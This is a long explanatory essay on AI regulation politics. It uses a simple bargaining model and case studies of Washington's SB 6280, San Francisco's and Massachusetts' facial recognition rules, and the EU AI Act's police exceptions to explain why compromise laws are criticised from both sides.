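# Why compromise AI rules draw criticism from both safety advocates and industry

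## Who supports and opposes AI rules, and why both can dislike the same bill

A compromise rule on artificial intelligence (AI) is a law or bill that legislators changed to win or keep the support of groups that wanted different things. Most AI laws that pass are compromises, and many draw public criticism both from people who want them stricter and from people who want them looser. This happened with American laws on police use of facial recognition, the European Union's AI Act, and California's bills on frontier models (the most capable general AI models, which laws usually define by the amount of computation used to train them). In 2026 the bargaining moved to Congress, where it concerns a national framework and preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject.

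The two sides that news reports often call "industry" and "safety advocates" are each divided internally, and those labels leave out several of the disagreements that shape a bill.

### The groups and what they usually want

Civil-liberties groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the European network EDRi, work mainly on surveillance, discrimination and individual rights. They tend to ask for bans on some uses of AI, especially by police and border authorities, and for outside checks on the rest. In a typical demand, PICUM, a Brussels organisation for the rights of undocumented migrants, told the European Commission in 2020 that compliance with a future AI law "must be evaluated by a trusted external actor", with no reliance on self-regulation (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, *AI Regulation in the European Union*, 2023).

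Catastrophic-risk groups, such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, worry that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. They ask for duties on the few companies that train such models. A bill can give them nearly everything they want and still contain nothing that a civil-liberties group wants. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, current American state bills of this kind define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so a wrongful arrest after a false face match falls far below the threshold.

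Labour unions care most about jobs and about machines that make decisions about workers. In the same European consultation, a trade union body wanted the law to ban machine-learning software from making decisions about workers unless someone can explain how it reached them. Unions also have a stake in their employers doing well, so they seldom oppose the technology itself.

The frontier laboratories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others) carry most of the duties in a frontier-model law. They are also best able to pay for compliance, and many already publish safety policies. CSIS reads their voluntary commitments as a preference for flexible rules that leave decisions to the company, which need not mean they want weak safety measures. Start-ups and their investors worry about fixed compliance costs, which weigh more on small firms. A start-up that builds on someone else's model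 may also fear duties it cannot meet. Trade associations speak for many members, so they tend to resist any duty that a sizeable share of those members dislikes. The European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, told the Commission that strict liability for AI "would have a chilling effect on innovation".

Police forces and other public bodies that use AI are a separate group from safety advocates and industry. They do not sell AI but want to keep using it, so they usually oppose bans and more readily accept conditions such as training, record-keeping and published policies.

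In the 2026 midterm elections, people from the same AI laboratory, and from the same investment firm, are funding opposing campaigns over AI rules, so the debate does not divide neatly into two blocs. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours lighter regulation, and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the committee's $25 million for the first quarter came entirely from venture capital. Futurism lists the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman among its backers. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a rival group, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). The two networks disagree about who should regulate as well as how much. Leading the Future seeks one national framework in place of separate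 state rules, according to the Texas Tribune (2026), while Public First Action wants to keep state authority, protect whistleblowers and make developers of advanced AI tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. In June, two Democratic operatives set up a third body, Guardrails Alliance, to oppose Leading the Future. Its backers include union members, AI safety researchers, current and former OpenAI employees, and a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

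The groups are closer on general principles than their advertising suggests. Tallberg and colleagues analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation, which asked how important respondents found six kinds of mandatory requirement, including human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules. On a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), they estimate an average of 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic bodies, 4.72 for non-governmental organisations and 4.76 for a mixed category that includes unions and public authorities. Technology firms averaged 4.06, which was statistically indistinguishable from other businesses. The gap between businesses and the other groups is wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, but even the business average is well above the scale's midpoint.

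This sort of agreement was easy in 2020, though, because there was no draft law whose costs anyone could estimate. When the European Parliament adopted its position on a draft law in June 2023, about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for looser rules.

### Formal positions on a bill

Lobbyists use more exact terms for positions on a bill than journalists do. Definitions vary a little between organisations. The ones below follow *Legislative Bill Positions*, the California State PTA's guide to its own lobbying as a parents' and teachers' association, except for "neutral", which follows the state's school administrators in ACSA (2010).

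- Support: the group works for the bill's passage.
- Support if amended: the group would back the bill except for some part of it, and will work for passage if the author changes that part.
- Neutral: the group neither supports nor opposes.
- Oppose unless amended: the group objects to particular provisions and will drop its opposition if the author makes named changes.
- Oppose: the group works for the bill's defeat.

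A group that takes the position "oppose unless amended" is threatening to fight a bill while offering to negotiate. The school administrators' definition stresses the threat (they will seek the bill's defeat until it meets their concerns), while the parents' association stresses working with the author on new wording. If the bargaining succeeds, the group usually drops its opposition without supporting the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, moved from opposed to neutral on a wildlife corridors bill because of amendments made on 22 May, according to its bill tracker (CalChamber, 2015). Public bodies use the same labels. The California Board of Registered Nursing took the position "Support, If Amended" on a 2025 bill about AI and misleading health-care titles. On another bill it was "Neutral, Seeking Amendment", which shows that a neutral body may still be bargaining for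 changes.

Groups that lobby Congress ask for changes to a bill more often than they oppose it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, used AI models to extract or infer 279,104 positions that 12,032 groups took on federal bills between 2009 and 2022. Of these, 79,303 were support, 11,162 (4 percent) were opposition, and 188,639 were either requests for amendments or mere monitoring of a bill. The researchers combined those last two categories after their models struggled to identify amendment requests, so the combined figure overstates how common such requests are. In a smaller set, which a language model labelled from the lobbyists' own descriptions, 9,317 positions sought amendments, about 1.6 times the 5,706 that opposed a bill, and 42,299 only monitored one.

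The position a group records also depends on its audience. Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024), in *CHORUS*, collected about 13 million positions from 17 state legislatures. In Colorado, 57.5 percent of the positions in lobbying disclosures were neutral, compared with 7.3 percent in public testimony. They suggest that groups prefer to negotiate over wording in private, and that some register as neutral to hide their real view. Part of the Colorado difference may come from the disclosure forms, which have no "neutral" box. Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) lists the state's categories as supporting, opposing, amending and monitoring. Either way, public hearings are a poor guide to what groups would accept.

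Critics compare a bill with the one they would have written, so they can criticise it without wanting it to fail. Lobbyists deciding whether to try to kill the bill have to compare it with the fallback, which is what their group expects to happen if it fails. The fallback could be no rule, an older rule, a ballot measure, or a stricter bill next year.

### A scale of strictness

The distinction comes from a standard model in political economy. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local budget referendums, in which officials propose a level of spending and voters can only accept or reject it. Voters compare the proposal with what the law prescribes if they vote no. The worse that fallback is for them, the larger the budget they will approve, even when it is far more than they wanted.

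Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 (no rule) to 10, industry's ideal is 2, a group of advocates has an ideal of 10, and both expect 0 if the bill fails. Each side prefers whichever outcome is closer to its ideal, a usual simplification that Lupia (2004) sets out in teaching notes on the model. A group with ideal *i* and fallback *f* therefore prefers a bill at *b* when |*b* − *i*| is smaller than |*f* − *i*|.

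On a scale of strictness, no rule is at 0, industry's ideal rule is at 2 and the safety advocates' ideal is at 10. A bill at 5 is too strict for industry and too weak for the advocates, so both criticise it. Industry would rather see it fail, because the bill is 3 steps from its ideal and no rule is only 2 steps away. The advocates should want it to pass despite their complaints, because the bill is 5 steps from their ideal and no rule is 10. If the bill is weakened to 3, both sides prefer it to no rule, though both still have grounds to criticise it and the advocates have more than before.

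| Bill | Expected if it fails | Industry (ideal 2): distance to bill, to fallback | Advocates (ideal 10): distance to bill, to fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 for both | 3, 2: prefers failure | 5, 10: prefer the bill |
| 3 | 0 for both | 1, 2: prefers the bill | 7, 10: prefer the bill |
| 5 | 6 for industry, 0 for advocates | 3, 4: prefers the bill | 5, 10: prefer the bill |
| 5 | 6 for both | 3, 4: prefers the bill | 5, 4: prefer failure |

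With a fallback of 0, industry will accept any bill up to a strictness of 4. A drafter who wants the strictest bill that industry won't fight should therefore set it just below 4, and should expect both safety advocates and industry to complain when it passes.

In the third row the bill is again at 5, and only industry's expectations have changed. Companies have come to think that, without a federal law, many states will pass their own laws, with a combined burden of about 6, so they now prefer a bill they would have fought before. Something similar happened with American carmakers in 1967. In an interview in BloombergQuint's *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (2018), the political scientist David Vogel recounts that they did not much mind California's emission standards while no other state had any. When New York began to talk about setting standards too, they asked Washington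 for uniform federal rules that would stop any state from setting its own. The AI industry likewise does not want policies that differ from state to state, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

In the last row, the advocates also expect 6, so they are better off waiting. No bill can satisfy both sides, because industry wants one below 6 and the advocates want one above it. The two sides can reach a deal only if they expect different outcomes or find something other than strictness to trade.

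Groups often disagree about what will happen if a bill fails, because they have to predict it. In September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that other states had declined to follow Colorado's AI law, and it judged across-the-board preemption probably unnecessary for the time being. But within a year, New York and Illinois had joined California in approving frontier-model laws. Groups also spend money to change what others expect. A campaign against state regulation reduces the regulation that industry expects to face if Congress does nothing, so industry will concede less to get a federal law.

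Who must comply, which harms count, who may sue, whether outsiders audit the company and whether state laws survive are separate choices in an AI bill. A group can find the same bill too strict on one and too weak on another, which is the main thing a single scale from weak to strict leaves out. A whole act rarely fits on such a scale, but some individual provisions do. For example, the EU set a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which extra duties apply, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), this was reportedly a middle ground between demands for 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>.

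A drafter who can bundle several things into one bill may gain a great deal of power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) models a drafter who can add payments to a proposal and follow it with further proposals. This drafter gets their favourite policy whatever the initial fallback was, and needs only three rounds under any voting rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. Real drafters have less control over timing and spending, but the result is a reason not to read too much into the fallback alone.

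Romer and Rosenthal also acknowledged that they assumed a single vote, no trading of votes across issues, no coalitions and no uncertainty about what voters want. Another limit for AI bills is that legislators vote and interest groups do not. Legislators can pass a bill over a group's objection if they think they can withstand the political opposition. Groups may also exaggerate their complaints to get a better draft or to reassure members who dislike compromise.

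### The laws and bills

Most of the dates below come from CSIS and from Chun and colleagues.

| Law or proposal | Place | Dates and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition laws | US cities and states | From 2019; some ban police use, others allow it on conditions |
| AI Act | European Union | Proposal April 2021, political agreement December 2023, in force August 2024 |
| SB 1047 | California | Introduction February 2024, governor's veto September 2024 |
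| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | US Congress | Congress dropped it in 2025 |
| SB 53 | California | Governor signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Passage June 2025, governor's signature December 2025 |
| Executive order against state AI laws | US president | December 2025 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Approval by mid-2026 |
| Federal framework proposals | US Congress and White House | White House recommendations March 2026; bills in Congress, none of them law by early December 2026 |

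## Ban or regulated use in American facial recognition laws

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored photographs of known people. It makes more mistakes with women and people of colour, and it lets the police follow people through public places. Civil-liberties groups and their allies in American legislatures broadly agree that government use of the software can do harm, but they disagree about whether the law should ban that use or set conditions, such as warrants, testing and public reports. Washington State's legislators considered both kinds of bill in 2019 and again in 2020, and passed a conditional one. Microsoft supported it, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the state's sheriffs and police chiefs opposed it.

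### Washington's rival bills

The ACLU drafted the stricter of the 2019 bills, HB 1654, according to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*. As introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1654* (2019) would have barred state and local agencies from obtaining or using a facial recognition system until three conditions were met. The attorney general had to certify that independent tests of the five most common systems showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. A task force from communities with a history of being surveilled had to report on the consequences for civil rights. And the legislature had to pass a new law restricting use, so the ban would have stayed in place if legislators deadlocked.

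Microsoft backed SB 5376, a data-protection bill that required notice of facial recognition in public places, and lobbied against HB 1654, a moratorium bill. The Washington House of Representatives' *HB 1654* (2019) summarises a hearing at which the company argued that rules should preserve good uses, such as reuniting missing children with their families, and that the moratorium bill blocked many of them. The Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs also opposed the moratorium. Opponents at the hearing described a facial match as an investigative lead, much like an anonymous tip. The ACLU opposed SB 5376 because it thought that notices would not reduce the use of facial recognition and that agencies would exploit an emergency exception.

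Neither bill passed. House committees cut HB 1654 down to a single rule, that police may not rely on a facial match alone to establish probable cause (Washington State Legislature, *Second Substitute House Bill 1654*, 2019). SB 5376 passed the Senate 46–1 but stalled in the House. According to Biometric Update's *Proposed Washington State facial recognition and data privacy law stalls in House*, many legislators in both parties thought its consumer protections and enforcement were too weak. One of its co-sponsors called this "a classic case of the perfect being the enemy of the good".

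In January 2020 Representative Debra Entenman introduced another moratorium, HB 2856. It would have covered government agencies as well as businesses open to the public until 1 July 2023, according to the Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020). The ACLU supported it too, but it never reached a floor vote.

### What SB 6280 requires

Senator Joe Nguyen, who was also a program manager at Microsoft, sponsored the conditional bill of 2020, SB 6280. At the first hearing, he sat on the dais while Microsoft's senior director of public policy testified in favour, according to a Wired article in MacSurfer's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*. Nguyen said he introduced the bill because agencies already used the technology "without much concern for the moral implications" (Washington Senate Democrats, 2020).

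The Senate passed one version in February, and the House passed a much stricter one in March. The Senate refused the House's changes and then rejected a first joint text. Both chambers passed a second joint text on 12 March, and Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March. The table draws on three legislative staff reports: the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), the Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) and the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020).

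| | Senate version | House version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of an agency's plans | None | Local council or equivalent body must approve | Agency only notifies that body |
| Warrants | For ongoing surveillance | For any surveillance | For ongoing surveillance, real-time identification and persistent tracking |
| Right to sue agencies | None | Court orders and legal fees | None |
| Private companies | No rules | Consent, testing and damages of at least $7,500 per violation | No rules |
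| Task force | Yes | Yes, with eight seats for advocacy groups | Governor vetoed it |
| Vote | 30–18 | 63–33 | Senate 27–21, House 53–43 |

Each chamber gave the final text fewer votes than it had given its own version. The civil-liberties groups lost most of what they had gained in the House, and the police still had more duties than they would have had without a law.

An agency that wants to use facial recognition must first file a notice of its purpose and then write an accountability report. The report covers matters such as error rates, data security and testing, and the public can comment on it. The ACLU of Washington objected that nobody has to approve the report and that agencies can use the software while they write it. Opponents in the Senate hearing complained that reporting requirements deter agencies from using certain technology. Legislative staff list arguments and witnesses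 separately, so this complaint may have come from the sheriffs' association or from Motorola Solutions, a police equipment supplier, both of which testified against the bill. The Association of Washington Cities (2020) also opposed the bill. After the House committee made it stricter, the association warned members that they would have to suspend existing programmes.

The warrant rule has exceptions for emergencies and for court orders to find a missing person or identify a dead one. The law also keeps the probable-cause rule from HB 1654. The ACLU considered the warrant rule too narrow because police can still search a database for a face from a recorded image without a warrant. It also said that agencies could surveil whole crowds at football stadiums without restriction. That claim seems inconsistent with the final text, which restricts real-time identification, though police could record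 a crowd and search the footage later. Opponents on the other side were concerned about needing search warrants and said the bill limited the police's ability to enforce public safety laws.

When an agency uses facial recognition in decisions about housing, jobs, health care or other important matters, a person with authority to change the decision must review it. The ACLU read this clause as permission to deny people housing or food based on a face match, and argued that human reviewers tend to defer to computers. Microsoft considered the clause an important check. Both readings have some basis, since the clause sets a condition on such decisions but implies that agencies may make them.

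Vendors must let outsiders test their software for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the software. If the tests find material differences, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce them. Critics in the House hearing asked who would approve the plan and what would happen if it failed. Another objection was that the rule disadvantaged small developers, many of whom sell specialised products to governments and do not make them publicly available. These developers wanted the option of using tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

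Because the act includes no private right to sue, people who think an agency has violated it cannot use it to take the agency to court. The ACLU said that if agencies ignored the rules, "nothing will happen to them". The task force was the main remaining way for affected communities to influence policy, and Inslee vetoed it because the budget had no money for it, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*. The legislature had finished bargaining by then, so the advocates could not ask for anything in return.

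### Why the ACLU preferred no law

The ACLU, which wanted a moratorium, opposed SB 6280 and gave two reasons for thinking it worse than no new law. One was that the first version undermined privacy protections that people already had under the state constitution. If so, existing law was stricter than the bill in at least some respects, and a group that wanted strict rules had reason to prefer no new law to a weak one.

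The other reason, according to the ACLU, is that weak rules "threaten to legitimize the infrastructural expansion" of facial recognition. Once a legislature sets terms for agencies' use of a technology, a police department can buy it with less political risk, and legislators may consider the question of a ban settled. One opponent told the House committee that the industry wanted weak rules so that it could avoid a debate about whether to allow the technology at all.

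Suppose that on the scale, no rule is a 0, SB 6280 is a 3 and a moratorium is a 10. If the bill passes, there will be no moratorium. If it fails, the state later adopts a moratorium with probability *p*, and otherwise there is no rule. For a group whose ideal is 10, the expected distance from its ideal is 7 with the law and 10(1 − *p*) without it, so the group should oppose the bill if *p* is above 0.3. If the law also encourages agencies to buy so many systems that it is worth only 1 to the group, the threshold falls to 0.1. If the law is worse than no rule, the group should oppose it even when a moratorium has no chance.

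A moratorium looked unlikely in Washington State, where committees had gutted one bill and another had died without a vote. The prospects were better elsewhere. At least seven American cities had blocked government use of facial recognition by then, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*, and the ACLU pointed to a possible federal moratorium.

Some evidence suggests that the law helped spread the conditional approach. Biometric Update reported that bills in California, Maryland, South Dakota and Idaho mirrored text from the Washington bill, and that a Microsoft lobbyist had given a draft of it to lawmakers in Hawaii, who considered a moratorium instead. This evidence does not show that Washington agencies bought more facial recognition because of SB 6280, which is the more serious part of the ACLU's prediction.

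### Microsoft and the "bootleggers and Baptists"

Microsoft made its case for the law in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, published on the day of the signing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, recalled that the company had asked in 2018 for a "legal floor" to prevent a commercial race to the bottom, in which careful vendors would lose customers to careless ones unless the law bound both. Smith also argued that customers do not want flawed software but cannot judge its accuracy without independent tests, so a testing requirement would help the market reward better products. He wanted legislators to discuss how agencies should use facial recognition, since debates about whether to ban it had ended in gridlock.

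Economists have a less flattering explanation for why some companies support regulation. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its name from American laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers (illegal sellers of alcohol) support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that durable social regulation needs both groups. The moral campaigners give politicians a public justification, and the businesses that expect to profit help pay for the political work.

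According to Yandle, the businesses care more about the details of a rule than its principle. Bootleggers want bars to close on Sundays but would not support a ban on Sunday drinking. One of his examples is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers at all new coal-fired power plants, including those that burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal, because it gave power companies less reason to switch to cleaner coal.

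SB 6280 partly fits this account. Microsoft supported only regulation that let it keep selling facial recognition to governments. ETCentric, summarising the Wall Street Journal, described the law as a win for the company in what technology firms saw as a multibillion-dollar market. The complaint about small developers suggests that the testing rule may also have favoured large firms, because a company that already offers its software through an API can comply cheaply. But vendors could use "other technical capability" in place of an API, so the law, unlike the scrubber rule, did not force everyone to use a single method. Microsoft probably gained more from avoiding a ban than from any burden on its competitors.

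The account fits the civil-liberties groups less well. Baptists and bootleggers want the same restriction for different reasons, but the civil-liberties groups in Washington wanted a different law from Microsoft's and fought the one that passed. Yandle does allow for bootleggers who "show up in Baptist costumes", meaning companies that make the moral argument themselves, which is roughly what the opponent in the House hearing accused the industry of doing. Microsoft's support for SB 6280 is consistent with both that accusation and the reasons Smith gave, since a company would have preferred the bill to a moratorium whether it believed in a legal floor or wanted to protect its sales.

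Unlike Microsoft, Motorola Solutions and the Security Industry Association testified against the bill. Axon, which makes police body cameras, testified without taking a side.

### San Francisco's ban

San Francisco had already chosen a ban. Its Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 for the ordinance on 14 May 2019 (Thadani, 2019, *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition surveillance technology*). The city was the first in America to forbid its police and other departments to use facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*).

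The committee version of the ordinance, in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), combines regulated use with a ban. Departments that want licence-plate readers, drones or most other surveillance equipment must write an impact report and get the supervisors' approval for a policy on its use. The ordinance bans facial recognition because the supervisors found that its danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and judged that conditions would not be enough.

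The ban has exceptions. A department may receive information from facial recognition that it did not request, as long as it logs this. The ban does not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves by certifying in writing that they need a particular technology for an investigation or prosecution. Private companies can still use facial recognition, because the ordinance applies only to the city. Privacy advocates praised the ordinance, while critics thought it might go too far. The police department estimated that complying with the whole ordinance would take two to four full-time employees.

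### The Massachusetts compromise

In December 2020 the Massachusetts legislature passed S.2963, a large police-reform bill that strictly limited facial recognition. The bill barred public agencies from using the technology without express legal authority. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, police could search the state's driver's licence photographs with a warrant, or without one in an emergency involving immediate danger of death or serious injury, in which case they had to give a judge a sworn statement.

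Some supporters of a complete ban accepted these conditions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that wants to end all government use of facial recognition, urged Massachusetts legislators to keep the section, which EFF (2020) described as a prohibition. POGO (2020), a government watchdog that accepts some police use, praised the same section as "well-balanced limits". The civil-liberties groups therefore cannot have opposed Washington's law just because it allowed use under conditions. The Massachusetts bill prohibited use except for what it allowed police to do, whereas Washington's law let agencies do anything it did not restrict.

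Governor Charlie Baker returned the bill on 10 December. In the accompanying letter, *Senate No. 2975* (Baker, 2020), he proposed deleting the limits on facial recognition and expanding a study of the technology instead. He wrote that the limits ignored the technology's role in solving crime, citing the convictions of a child rapist and an accomplice to a double murder, and threatened not to sign the bill unless the legislature addressed his proposed changes. He also told the radio station WBUR that he would not sign a bill that "bans facial recognition", according to GPB's *Massachusetts Pioneers Rules For Police Use Of Facial Recognition Tech*. Senator Sonia Chang-Díaz, one of the reform's leaders, replied that the bill was never a ban, and she thought that calling it one had helped Baker loosen it.

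Baker's veto threat was credible because the House had passed the bill by only 92–67, short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. But Baker also wanted most of the police reform, so the legislature had something to bargain with. His amendment struck out sections 24 to 29. The reply of 21 December, in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2981* (2020), struck out the same sections except section 26, on facial recognition. The two sides settled on a weaker version of that section, and Baker signed the bill on 31 December.

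The final rule, the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 220*, requires police to get a court order for most facial recognition searches. They can get one by showing reasonable grounds to believe that the information would be "relevant and material" to a criminal investigation, which is a lower standard than a warrant requires. The emergency exception now covers a "substantial risk of harm", with no mention of death or serious injury. Police must send their requests to the motor vehicle registry, the state police or the FBI and document every search, and the state publishes annual statistics. Legislators gave a study commission the disputes over warrants and disclosure to defendants.

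Previously, police could get a search by emailing a photograph to the registry. Carol Rose, the director of the ACLU of Massachusetts, called the new standard "important but fairly low" and said it would at least stop officers from looking up a former spouse, for example. The group later criticised the "much weaker language" and backed a new bill modelled on the version Baker had rejected. In January 2025, legislators filed another strict bill, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *House Docket, No. 794* (2025).

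## Exceptions and thresholds in the EU AI Act

The European Union also had to choose between banning facial recognition and regulating its use. Its AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in listed cases. Such exceptions let opponents of a technology keep a ban in the law while its users keep the uses they care about most. A threshold similarly keeps a duty in the law but applies it only to companies or systems above a certain line. The Act has exceptions for the police, a threshold for developers of the most capable models, and a filter for high-risk uses that combines features of an exception and a threshold.

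### How the EU agrees on a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each decide what they want to change. Negotiators from all three then try to agree on a common text in private talks known as a trilogue. As Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) explains, Parliament and the Council must both approve the result, so either can block it.

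The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal banned some uses of AI, imposed strict duties on high-risk ones, required only transparency for a class that includes chatbots, and added no obligations for the rest. EU governments agreed on their position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the trilogue began that evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks over three days. Parliament gave its final approval by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

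Negotiators were under time pressure. Spain chaired the Council in late 2023 and wanted to finish before the European elections of 2024, in which observers expected far-right parties to gain seats, and before Viktor Orbán's Hungary took the chair later that year (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*). Members of Parliament who wanted strict limits on police use of AI had the most to lose from a delay, since the next Parliament might not share their view. This gave governments an advantage in negotiating those limits.

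### What groups told the Commission in 2020

Before drafting the Act, the Commission held a public consultation from 20 February to 14 June 2020. Tallberg and colleagues took their 505 submissions from this consultation, which drew more submissions than any later one on the law. They started with 1,216 responses and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. The rest came from companies and business associations (201), non-governmental organisations (109), academic bodies (85), and unions, public authorities and others (110).

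All these groups supported mandatory requirements, though businesses did so somewhat less than the rest. The consultation also asked how much respondents worried about six possible problems with AI, including danger to safety, discrimination and actions that nobody can explain. On the same scale from 1 to 5, the estimated average level of concern was 3.92 for businesses, 4.39 for academic bodies, 4.60 for non-governmental organisations and 4.57 for the others. Technology firms scored about 0.4 points lower than other businesses, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation focused more on concerns than on opportunities.

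Businesses in countries with a strong commercial AI sector wanted looser rules. Their predicted support for mandatory requirements falls from about 4.4 to 4.1 as the sector's strength rises from 0 to 10 on the study's index. This fits the later behaviour of France and Germany, which both have AI companies to protect and resisted rules on AI models in 2023. But the difference is small, and the study measured the views of organisations, not governments.

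The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of all organisations with a stake in AI, and the researchers do not generalise beyond them. The questions were also very broad. A company could call human oversight "very important" without saying which systems should need it, whether the police should be exempt, or how capable a model must be before its developer has to test it for dangers. The parties disputed these details in 2023, and the consultation scores are little help in predicting the outcome.

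### Live facial recognition in public

The Act's term for live facial recognition is "real-time remote biometric identification". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this means identifying people without significant delay by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count, because the phone only checks that its user is who they claim to be.

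The Commission's 2021 proposal banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of crime, preventing attacks and catching suspects. For suspects, the offence had to appear in the EU's rules on arrest warrants and carry a sentence of at least three years. The EU's data protection authorities asked for a complete ban in June 2021. According to *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* (Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, 2023), some governments asked for the opposite that month, a separate law on police use of AI, but found little support. The Council kept the Commission's approach in its 2022 position and added more offences.

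In June 2023, Parliament voted 335 to 235 for a full ban on live facial recognition in public spaces. It rejected an amendment from the centre-right European People's Party that would have restored exceptions for missing people, terrorist attacks and wanted criminals (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the Act, pointed out that the police could still search recorded footage after a serious crime, with a judge's permission. The other, Brando Benifei, accused the centre-right of breaking an agreement between the parties made in committee.

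Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas argue against a full ban because it would stop the police from using the technology to find missing children or prevent a terrorist attack. They also argue that getting a judge's permission to search recorded footage could take so long that a suspect escapes, and they ask why the Commission restricted live identification by the police but not by private companies, as if it trusted companies more. The risk of delay is a reason to let the police ask for permission afterwards in an emergency, which the Commission had already proposed for live identification. The objection about missing children is harder to answer, because a full ban would prevent those searches. Supporters of a ban have to argue that the searches are not worth the surveillance of everyone else who walks past the camera.

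Governments argued for exceptions in private. Maggiore and colleagues read more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. The documents show that in November 2022 France insisted that the exclusion of security and defence from the Act "must be maintained at all costs". A year later, France and six other countries wanted a longer list of crimes for which the police could use live identification, and Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban. Spain defended crime-prediction software as an important tool for the police. France also wanted to keep software that could search for a person wearing a religious or political badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism.

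By November 2023, the negotiators were discussing a trade in which Parliament would accept some live identification in return for bans on other uses, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. They left the subject until the last day. One official told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were exhausted when they started on the prohibitions at six in the morning, after a night of talks. Parliament's side was also divided. Henning reported in *The Member States' Wish List* that Tudorache seemed to support the Council's demands for a time, as did the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, whose party governed Spain and wanted a successful deal. Benifei, also a Social Democrat, opposed the demands.

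Henning also published the text the Council proposed during those talks, which shows what Parliament won by holding out. The table compares the Council's text with the earlier positions and with the law, whose full wording is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Council text, December 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Ban with exceptions | Full ban | Ban with exceptions | Ban with exceptions |
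| Suspects the police may look for | Offences from the arrest warrant rules, sentence of at least three years | None | 19 offences, maximum sentence of at least four years | 16 offences, maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Who must give permission | Judge or independent authority | Not applicable | Judge | Judge or independent authority |
| Permission in an emergency | During or after use | Not applicable | Request within 48 hours | Request within 24 hours |
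| Assessment of effects on rights | None | Not applicable | Can follow in an emergency | Must come first |

Parliament did not get its main demand, but it did secure a shorter list of crimes and tighter deadlines. The law is looser than the Council's own text in one respect, because an independent authority can give permission instead of a judge.

The police may now use live identification in public if it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

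- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
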